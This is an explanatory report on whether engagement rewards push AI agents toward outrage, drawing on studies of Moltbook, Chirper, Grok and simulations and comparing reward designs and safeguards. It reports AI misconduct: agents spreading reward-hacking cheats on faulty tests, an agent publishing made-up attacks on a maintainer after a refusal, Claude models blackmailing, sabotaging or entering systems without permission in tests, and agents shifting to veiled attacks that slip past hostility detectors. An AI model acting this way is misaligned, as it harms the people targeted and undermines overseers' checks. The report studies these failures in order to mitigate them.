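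These war-game results are a poor guide to how an agent would treat a councillor or a volunteer. The games offer force as a move, and a model may use it because it is a sensible way to play or because force is common in war stories. Escalation in these games means using more force against a rival state, which requires no moral blame or angry language. The games also have no public to like or share a threat, so they can't test whether public approval teaches a model to make more threats.

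## What happens when agents post to one another

Other agents can read what an agent posts in public. If an angry post gets attention and other agents copy it, outrage could spread through a network without anyone training a model to use it. Studies of agent networks suggest that agents influence one another, but none of them shows a network growing angrier because angry posts got more attention.

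### The loop

The process would work like this:

1. An agent publishes a post, such as an attack on the councillor over the lead pipes.
2. People and other agents like it, reply to it or ignore it.
3. Their response reaches an agent (the author or an onlooker) through its memory, its next prompt or the data that developers use to train its model.
4. That agent's next post changes, and the loop begins again.

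Researchers have observed the first two steps at scale on Moltbook. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers about a million posts and 3.2 million comments from the site's first month. About two-thirds of the posts got no comments, and replies to replies were rare, so most agents had little feedback to learn from.

The third step depends on how the operator sets up the agent. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a configuration file with instructions for a Moltbook agent to keep no memory between sessions, which means the agent can't carry a lesson from one session to the next. Lessons could also reach a later model through training data, though more slowly. People have already published collections of Moltbook posts that a developer could use for training, but any effect on a later model is conjecture so far.

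Evidence on the fourth step conflicts. Feng and colleagues found that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their later posts strayed further from their stated personas. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared agents' later posts with their earlier successful and unsuccessful ones. The later posts were no closer to the successful ones than expected by chance.

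The evidence that upvotes affect how often agents post is weak, and they could do so without affecting what agents write, as likes do in the model of Instagram users described earlier. Feng and colleagues calculated what share of an agent's posts came after its most upvoted one. If early posts had more time to collect upvotes, that share would be high even if agents ignored upvotes. The drift from personas may reflect only time, because agents' posts and comments on average became steadily less like their personas over their first week. Moltbook therefore offers little evidence that agents learn what to write from approval, although an agent instructed to maximise upvotes might behave differently.

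### Hostility on Moltbook

*When Agents Talk* classed 18.28% of 228,684 Moltbook posts as harmful, mostly for manipulation rather than open hostility. Manipulative posts, which included appeals to fear, false urgency and excessive flattery, made up 12.88% of all posts. Human reviewers disagreed with the software most often about this category, which probably includes some harmless posts. Only 3.7% of all posts were toxic, meaning they contained insults, harassment or hatred. The remaining harmful posts were mainly scams and other malicious content.

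People posing as agents may account for about half of Moltbook's activity, which makes these figures harder to interpret. On the afternoon of 31 January 2026, two accounts that probably belonged to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. Most carried the slogan "No more humans", so someone who looked only at the raw data could mistake them for thousands of agents turning against humanity. If the software counted all 7,179 posts as harmful, removing them would lower the harmful share from 18.3% to 15.6%.

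Even a real agent's hostility may come from the personality file its operator wrote. Readers usually can't see that file, so they can't tell whether the agent learned its tone on the site or already had it. It is also unclear whether the matplotlib agent became more combative after spending time on Moltbook or was that way from the start.

Hostility also wasn't the obvious route to attention. Among posts with more than 50 comments, those about philosophy and identity drew more engagement on average than the larger groups of technical posts. The averages for some topics show how differently comments and upvotes can behave:

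| Topic | Average comments | Average upvotes |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and subjective experience | 2,584 | 101 |
| AI religion | 1,752 | 59 |
| Long-term memory | 780 | 27 |
| Coordination between agents | 478 | 13 |
| Problems testing software connections | 4,000 | 15 |
| Authenticity online | 10,149 | 6 |

Connection tests probably got more attention than consciousness because of how agents are prompted, not because agents found them more interesting. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains that a scheduled routine, called a heartbeat, wakes agents up and prompts them to comment but has no step for upvoting. One provocative account had a post with 99,463 listed comments and two upvotes.

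Accounts with negative scores averaged 63 comments per post, well above the site average. The most popular accounts averaged 132 comments and about eight upvotes. An agent rewarded for comments could therefore learn to provoke, but it would mostly be exploiting a timer. Writing longer posts might work just as well, since posts of at least 500 words got a response 85% of the time, compared with 17% for posts of ten words or fewer.

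Feng and colleagues found that agents tended to withdraw when they met hostility instead of escalating. But threads with early conflict were more likely to have conflict later. Hostility may spread from one agent to the next, or some topics may start arguments at any stage of a thread.

Agents did object to spam. On 9 February 2026, automated posts for a token-trading scheme made up 96% of everything published on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in communities about other subjects, and 305 of them were complaints. In one, an agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Complaints like this seem fair, but they still count as outrage if they are angry enough.

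### Two results from Chirper

Chirper resembles X, but every account is a language model with a memory of its past posts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) examined 7 million posts by about 32,000 accounts. It classified 31% of the accounts as toxic, meaning that at least one of their posts scored above 0.5 on Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1.

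Toxic accounts got slightly more engagement per post than other accounts. But 80% of them got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones.

These results are compatible because the comparison between accounts also reflects everything else that makes an account popular. Suppose a well-known account gets 20 reactions to an ordinary post and 18 to a toxic one, while an obscure account that is never toxic gets 10. The well-known account gets more reactions than the obscure one even though its toxic post gets two fewer than its ordinary post. Accounts that post often also have more chances to write the single toxic post that puts them in the toxic group.

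The 80–20 split could even arise by chance. Suppose one post in ten gets 100 reactions, the rest get none, and toxicity makes no difference. An account's ordinary posts would average about 10 reactions. If it wrote one toxic post, that post would have a 90% chance of getting no reactions and a 10% chance of getting 100. Most accounts would then seem to do slightly better without toxicity, and a few would seem to do far better with it.

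An agent that learned from such data by comparing its own posts with one another would usually have a slight reason to avoid toxicity. But an operator who copied the accounts with the most engagement could spread toxicity without meaning to, because toxic accounts are overrepresented among them.

Hashemi and Macy also found signs that agents influenced one another. Over a year, the similarity between connected accounts' posts rose about sixfold, even among accounts that started without a personality prompt. Copying would produce such a rise, but the posts also became easier for software to recognise as AI-written, so the whole network may have been drifting toward one style.

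A small change in the prompt reduced the agents' stated willingness to repeat toxic posts. The researchers asked 500 accounts with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again. Accounts told to consider the possible harm first were 43% less willing. The researchers did not check what the accounts went on to post.

### How much comes from the prompt

Simulations let researchers choose what every agent sees and knows. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a network of 500 simulated Americans, mainly using GPT-4o-mini. Each had a profile, including party and political views, based on a respondent to an election survey. The agents could write posts about the news, repost other agents' posts and follow one another.

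The network split along party lines, with about 92% of follows staying within one political group. Larooij and Törnberg say this happened without a recommendation algorithm, but half of each agent's feed came from strangers, and the selection favoured posts with many reposts. A second version, which showed strangers' posts in chronological order, is a better test of their claim. The split remained in that version, but attention was spread more evenly, with the most-followed account having 56 followers on average, down from 203.

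Agents that were more partisan gained slightly more followers, but partisanship accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their follower counts. The link was stronger in the chronological version. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral.

However, the agents' partisanship came from their profiles, and no agent received a reward that could have changed its style. The researchers measured whom the agents followed, not how angry their posts were, and a network can divide into friendly groups that ignore one another. Rerunning the simulation with profiles that omit politics would show how much of the division the political details had caused.

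In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models imitate 1,186 X users who had discussed the 2024 US election. When the prompt gave only a user's political leaning, the models wrote few toxic replies. When it gave the user's biography and 30 of their tweets, the replies became more partisan and often more toxic. With this added detail, Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than the users themselves, whose rate was about 5%.

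The models tended to copy the most striking features of the sample tweets. Most produced replies more toxic than the typical tweet in the prompt. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did. When the prompt included a user's own tweets, the models portrayed even politically neutral users as partisans.

An agent that rereads its own posts could escalate its tone without any reward. If it exaggerates the angriest items in its file and saves the result, it has an angrier file to imitate in its next post. This is conjecture, since Nudo and colleagues studied only single replies and did not feed them back to the model.

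Arguing may also make a persona more extreme. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, gave four small models eight political personas, such as a far-right one with an aggressive style and a sarcastic tone. Persona explained more of the models' behaviour than the choice of model did. When the models answered a counter-argument, they stuck more closely to their ideology and produced more extreme content. But several personas called for aggression or condescension from the start, one of the four models also did all the scoring, and each exchange stopped after one reply.

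*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) tested how recommendations affect polarisation among 100 agents. Each agent's opinion about remote work was a number between −1 and 1, which the prompt described in words. After reading a post, the agent chose a new opinion. The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of these opinions, which rises as they spread out.

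Without recommendations, polarisation ended at 0.64. Recommending new connections, or showing posts to more people, raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. Much of this increase occurred because agents with recommendations read more posts. When the researchers compared runs with the same amount of reading, the increase was 0.04 to 0.08.

Moderate opinions became rarer even without recommendations, and the models' own tendencies probably contributed. In a separate test, agents that read a post from the opposing side moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. Real people may not do this as often.

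Aggression made the agents less persuasive. A mild post in favour of remote work moved 53% of opposing agents toward the writer's view. The share fell to 27% when the post also said that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. An agent rewarded for persuading other agents would therefore have a reason to stay polite, at least with opponents.

Some simulations match human behaviour. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of promoting verified news. Adding more news to their feeds increased their engagement with news, as in a comparable study of people. This supports using simulations to predict the direction of the effect of a simple change to a feed, but it provides little evidence about whether simulated anger follows the same course as human anger.

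### Agents among people

Most public settings mix agents with people. On X, anyone can tag Grok, the site's chatbot, and it replies in public. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 of these conversations from March to October 2025. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments.

Grok's replies got about 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversations. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage engagement. If they are right, a reward for replies might push Grok to take sides. But a good answer can also get few replies because it ended the argument.

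Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic, most often for obscenity and never for threats or attacks on anyone's identity. The real rate may be higher, because X could have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them. Three people read all the flagged replies and found that Grok was often playing a character at a user's request or matching the tone of a user who had been hostile first. In one case, a user swore at Grok and it swore back while explaining why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water.

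The whole loop occurs on a small scale when an agent matches a user's tone. The user's hostile message becomes part of the prompt and makes the agent's next post more hostile. This involves no reward, and the effect may end with the conversation.

People publish AI-written posts under their own names on LinkedIn, a professional network. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, used software to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much AI had contributed to each of 995,629 posts. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in this estimate was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments.

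Ordinary features of the posts accounted for almost all of this association. AI-assisted posts were longer, which explained about 60% of it, and contained fewer links, which explained another 34%. They also asked for engagement more often, and posts that asked for comments received about 60% more of them. Positive posts did better than negative ones, although AI-assisted posts were slightly less positive than the rest.

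LinkedIn authors whose use of AI grew also gained engagement and posted more often. Wu and colleagues caution that AI may not be the cause, since someone who has started to care about going viral may both use more AI and try harder in other ways. The data also don't separate approving comments from disapproving ones. Still, an agent that learned from the LinkedIn data would probably write longer posts, drop the links and ask for comments before it tried outrage. Length was also among the strongest predictors of a response on Moltbook.

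### Cheating that spreads between agents

The best evidence that agents pick up bad conduct from one another comes from programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to write code just to produce the answer the test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

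Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. These results come from several experiments with the same model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
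| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. The researcher planted one cheater in each network and removed the labels. After one round, 11% of agents were cheating on the first problem, and three rounds later 30% were. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% of the time for other agents. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%.

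None of this changed the models' weights, and the habit did not always last. In one experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again when they went straight on to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on the second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

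Outrage might spread in a similar way. An agent can read a high like count as a sign that a post is acceptable, much as Vaid's agents treated the word "accepted" as permission. Many of those agents cited the word in their written reasoning. If a teammate's success can outweigh an explicit ban on cheating, an attack's popularity might outweigh an instruction to be civil. Cheating also rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw honest teammates fail, and an agent on Moltbook would see many sober posts fail.

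But posting in public differs from Vaid's tests in important ways. Cheating was the only way to pass the tests, whereas a sober post can still succeed. The record gave agents working code to imitate, but models already know how to write an angry post. Likes are also a noisier signal than a test result of "Accepted". Developers may train models harder against abusing people than against gaming a test. And although agents on Moltbook could see hostile posts and the votes they received, they mostly withdrew from conflict.

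A direct test would replace the shared code with a feed of posts about a local dispute. The instructions would forbid personal attacks, and every agent would see one attack by another agent. Half would see it with many likes and half with none. If the agents that saw the likes attacked people more often, approval would probably be the cause. If both groups attacked people equally often, the agents would be copying whatever they read, and hiding the like counts would not help.

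## Reward designs that could make outrage stop paying

People who build or run an agent can change what it is rewarded for, how its model is trained and what it may publish. Penalising hostility is the easiest change, but it can teach an agent to disguise its hostility. Other rewards reduce the advantage of outrage, though some favour flattery or empty posts.

### Charging for hostility

The simplest design keeps the reward for engagement and subtracts something whenever software detects hostility:

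**reward = engagement − λ × detected hostility**

Detected hostility is 1 if the software flags a post and 0 if it doesn't, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. Suppose a sober post about the lead pipes gets the residents' agent 10 units of engagement and an inflammatory one gets 14. If the software flags half of all inflammatory posts and no sober ones, an inflammatory post loses λ/2 on average. The sober post then has the higher average reward only if λ/2 is more than 4, which means λ must be more than 8.

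Suppose the developer sets λ at 10. An open attack on the councillor now earns 9 on average, less than the sober post. But the agent also tries a veiled attack, a photograph of her with the caption "What kind of person lets children drink this?" If it also draws 14 units and the software flags it one time in ten, it earns 13 on average. Training will favour it, and λ would have to exceed 40 to stop that. As the agent switches to veiled attacks, the share of its attacks flagged by the software would drop from 50% to 10%, which the developer could easily mistake for success.

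Williams and colleagues got a similar result when they trained models on simulated users' ratings. Using a second model to filter out harmful replies during training helped in some settings, but in others the trained model became manipulative in subtler ways.

A very large λ also penalizes sober posts, because detectors make mistakes. If the software also flags one sober post in 20, the sober post wins only when λ × (0.10 − 0.05) is more than 4, so λ must exceed 80. At λ = 80, false alarms lower the reward for a sober post by 4 units on average. A post about a dull but important subject that draws only 3 units would then average below zero, and the agent would do better to publish nothing. If the software flags sober posts about poisoned children as often as it flags veiled attacks, no value of λ makes the sober post win.

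The choice of detector matters as much as λ. A detector that looks for insults will miss outrage in civil language, and one that looks for moral blame will flag fair complaints. Developers can at least check the agent with a second detector that they keep out of training, and have people read a sample of its posts, so that they aren't relying on the same test the agent learned to satisfy.

### A limit that engagement cannot buy off

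A post can be popular enough to outweigh a penalty. Even with λ at 40 and a perfect detector, an attack that drew 100 extra units would be worth publishing. Under a fixed limit, a flagged post receives no reward, however popular it is.

But the limit still depends on detection. In the same example, an open attack would earn 7 on average (half of 14), less than the sober post's 10, so the limit deters it. A veiled attack would still earn more than the sober post, at 12.6. The fixed limit removes the incentive to chase a rare huge success, but it deters an ordinary veiled attack less than a λ of 41 would. The developer could make it stricter by also cancelling the reward for the agent's next three posts, which would lower the veiled attack's average to 9.6.

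Fixed limits work best when software can reliably check them. "Do not name a private individual" is easier to enforce than "do not be hostile", although an agent could still identify someone without a name, as in "the woman who runs the water committee". A ban on naming anyone would also block accurate reports that residents have good reason to want, such as one that a councillor had hidden test results.

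A limit that exists only in writing is even weaker. El and Zou's models made up figures despite instructions to stay faithful to their sources. *Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is central to their training, but the company warns that their behaviour may not always match it.

### Asking readers later

An operator could ask readers the next day whether they were glad they saw a post. The agent would then get no credit for a click that the reader regretted or for a furious reply.

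Rewarding the agent for readers' approval in a survey a day later would probably reduce outrage less than one might expect. When researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The councillor's critics may still be glad a day later that they read an attack on her. People who dislike the account are also less likely to answer its surveys, so approval would come mostly from those who already agree with it.

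Flattery might do even better, as the early popularity of the sycophantic GPT-4o suggests. Asking a narrower question, such as whether the post helped the reader decide what to do, would reward flattery less. Waiting longer to ask could also help, since readers who have learned that an accusation was false can give the post a lower rating.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

*Bridging Systems* (2023), by Ovadya and Thorburn, proposes rewarding content that builds understanding and trust across social divides. They apply the idea to three things that influence what people pay attention to, namely recommender systems, online group dialogue and discussions led by a human facilitator. X already uses a version for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to other people's posts. It publishes a note only if enough people who have tended to disagree in their past ratings find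 it helpful.

Suppose again that 12 of 20 residents blame the councillor and 8 support her. A simple bridging score is the approval rate in whichever group likes the post less:

| Post | Critics who approve | Supporters who approve | Total | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the councillor | 10 of 12 | 0 of 8 | 10 | 0% |
| Lead test results | 6 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 8 | 25% |
| Praise for local volunteers | 5 of 12 | 4 of 8 | 9 | 42% |

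The attack post ranks first when the reward is total approval. Under the bridging score it ranks last, but the praise post ranks above the one reporting test results. An agent trained on the bridging score might drift toward pleasant posts that contain nothing useful, because even accurate test results embarrass the council and annoy its supporters. The developer could reduce this problem by comparing only posts that make the same factual points.

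Bridging also discourages anger only across the divide it measures. Neither group has any loyalty to a water company based in another county, so an attack on its directors could please both. An agent could therefore look for a scapegoat whom both groups already dislike.

A small campaign may not be able to calculate the score, because it requires ratings from both sides and few of the councillor's supporters will follow an account that criticises her. If the agent could open its own accounts, it could also pose as one of her supporters.

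### Paying for results

The residents' group could reward its agent only for signatures, confirmed donations or replaced pipes, not for attention. In the petitions that Leach and colleagues studied, outrage was associated with more reposts but had no clear link to signatures. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer likewise drew a large audience but failed to get the code accepted.

This design rewards blandness or flattery only when they help achieve the goal. But as with Meta's ads, results are much rarer than clicks or shares. Developers can learn very little from one council vote about which of the 200 posts before it helped, so they may go back to rewarding attention.

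Rewarding results also doesn't rule out intimidation that works. If the agent frightens the councillor into changing her vote, it gets full credit.

### Keeping the model close to where it started

Developers can also keep the same reward but limit how far training changes the model. One method subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for drifting away from the original model. If an inflammatory post earns 4 more units of reward than a sober one, the optimal strategy in theory is to multiply the model's original odds of writing an inflammatory post by e^(4/β). If 1% of the model's drafts are inflammatory at the start, that share rises to about 2.7% when β is 4 and about 36% when β is 1. The penalty limits the increase but doesn't remove the incentive to write inflammatory posts.

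In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of such defences. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly elsewhere. The researchers fine-tuned small models on subtly harmful material about computer code, law, medicine and security, then asked them general questions on unrelated subjects.

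They also tested whether each defence got in the way of ordinary learning. In one test, the model had to do algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. These are averages of the results for the smaller of their two main models:

| Defence | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained field | Correct answers in altered algebra |
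|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34% |
| Penalty for drifting | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Selected good examples (5% extra data) | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% |

The penalty for drifting almost eliminated the side effect, but it also stopped the model from learning the altered algebra. It may interfere less in practice, since it did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it hardly knew. Most of the scores come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

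The selected examples were ordinary helpful answers that were much more probable under a well-behaved model than under deliberately corrupted ones. Kaczér and colleagues consider this the best defence overall because it prevented most of the side effect without blocking learning. It also left the harmful behaviour in the trained field fully intact, which the researchers wanted so that customers could still train models for unusual purposes.

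An agent rewarded for outrage, however, does its harm in the trained field. Mixing in good examples might stop an agent that writes angry campaign posts from insulting people who email it for help, but its posts could stay just as angry. The penalty for drifting looks more promising here because it cut harmful answers in the trained field by nearly half, provided the agent can do its legitimate work without changing much.

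Another defence worked well in fine-tuning but failed in reinforcement learning, the setting closest to rewarding agents for public impact. The researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward an "evil" pattern during training, so that its weights would adjust in the opposite direction. When they used reinforcement learning to teach a small model mathematics with this defence, its accuracy stayed at 66%, compared with 91% without it.

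### Teaching reasons as well as rules

Training can also give a model better reasons to refuse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a problem they had found in Anthropic's older models. In fictional tests, a model with a strong goal had a chance to pursue it by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took that chance in 22% of cases on average.

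Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate then fell to about 3% with examples in which the assistant also explained the values behind its choice.

In a third set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, with no temptations for the AI itself. This set worked as well as the best of the others with about one twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

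A developer could train an agent for the residents' group in the same way, using conversations in which someone asks how to criticise an official and the assistant explains why the official deserves accuracy and a chance to reply. That might help the agent avoid veiled attacks that no rule describes, which a list of banned words would not do.

Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. But Anthropic designed that reinforcement learning to produce a well-behaved assistant. Training that rewards an agent for getting content shared would work against what the agent had learned, perhaps for months.

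Researchers at the same company are less confident that such lessons generalize. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the model's behaviour in separate audits.

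There is evidence on the other side in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

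These results are compatible if training generalises well when researchers can measure the fault. Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public tests. A similar test for outrage would have to tell a fair accusation from an unfair one, which requires knowing what the councillor did.

### Controls on a working agent

Operators who can't retrain a model still control its input. If the residents' group removes likes, shares and view counts from everything the agent reads, the agent can't learn from them that angry posts get more attention. It should still receive questions and corrections so that it can fix mistakes, such as a wrong date for the council meeting.

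Hiding the numbers removes only one of the ways agents can learn to use outrage. An agent can still see which posts drew long arguments, and the group may itself copy whichever instructions got the most shares. Agents can also imitate one another without any sign of approval, as the cheating agents in Vaid's networks did.

Requiring human approval before an agent posts about a named person is a stronger control, and it would have given the matplotlib agent's operator a chance to stop the attack. An agent that writes 20 posts a day and names someone in a tenth of them needs only two approvals a day, but a company with 10,000 such agents would need 20,000, or about 670 hours of reading at two minutes each. Reviewers with that workload will approve most posts without much thought. Review also does little good if the reviewer wants the attack or earns a bonus when posts are shared.

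Some agents cause harm because they treat failure as unacceptable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems without permission during security tests. The company attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The agent that attacked Shambaugh also kept going after a refusal that should have ended the matter.

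Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct that would require its AI models to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's report of September 2026. The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027 and keep them under human control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It would also bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence of its effect.

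Telling a model that it may fail will have little influence in training if failure always earns zero reward. The developer could give some reward for stopping and reporting the obstacle, but too much would teach the agent to give up. If stopping earns 3 units and an honest attempt has a 20% chance of earning 10, the attempt earns only 2 on average, so the agent gets more reward by stopping at once.

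### Who bears the cost

At present, the target of an attack suffers most of the harm. Shambaugh had to publicly answer made-up claims about himself, while the operator stayed anonymous and lost little besides the agent.

The safeguards would shift some of this burden to other parties. Human approval takes the operator's time, and a penalty for hostility may reduce the campaign's reach. Better training costs the developer money, although Kaczér and colleagues' preferred defence adds only about 5% to the training data. Users may spend less time on a platform that shows hostile material less often, though experimental estimates of the reduction vary. Operators, developers and platforms therefore don't have much reason to adopt safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

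If operators were legally liable for compensating people whom their agents defamed or harassed, they would have a reason to read posts before publication. They could choose the cheapest precaution, so the law would not need to specify a detector or a value of λ. Liability also suits many cases because the operator picks the agent's goal, personality file and level of supervision, and failing to read a post would count as carelessness rather than an excuse.

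How well damages deter attacks depends on how often targets win, as in the penalty formula. Suppose an attack brings a campaign £500 in extra donations, and one target in 20 sues successfully. Damages would have to exceed £10,000 before attacks lost money on average. Many operators are anonymous, live abroad or couldn't pay, and most targets can't afford a lawsuit.

Defamation law could also harm legitimate campaigns. A councillor who really hid the test results could threaten to sue, and a volunteer group might delete an accurate post because it couldn't afford to defend it. Because defamation law mostly concerns false statements, it would do little to stop an agent that stirs up fury with selected facts or sends thousands of friendly but unwanted emails.

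Extending liability to developers would reach companies that can pay. It makes sense where a company sells an agent for public campaigning and trains it on engagement, since that company chose the reward. The case is much weaker for volunteers who publish free software such as OpenClaw. They can't see what an operator writes in the personality file, and they might stop publishing if they had to answer for every use of their software. Platforms are in between, because they can't check every accusation before it appears but can act once the target complains.

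Liability seems most justified for operators who let an agent publish about named people without review. Courts would still need to know who ordered what, and outsiders cannot establish that in the matplotlib case. Requiring operators to log their instructions and the metrics shown to the agent would be a very small burden on them and make it much easier for a target to prove a claim.
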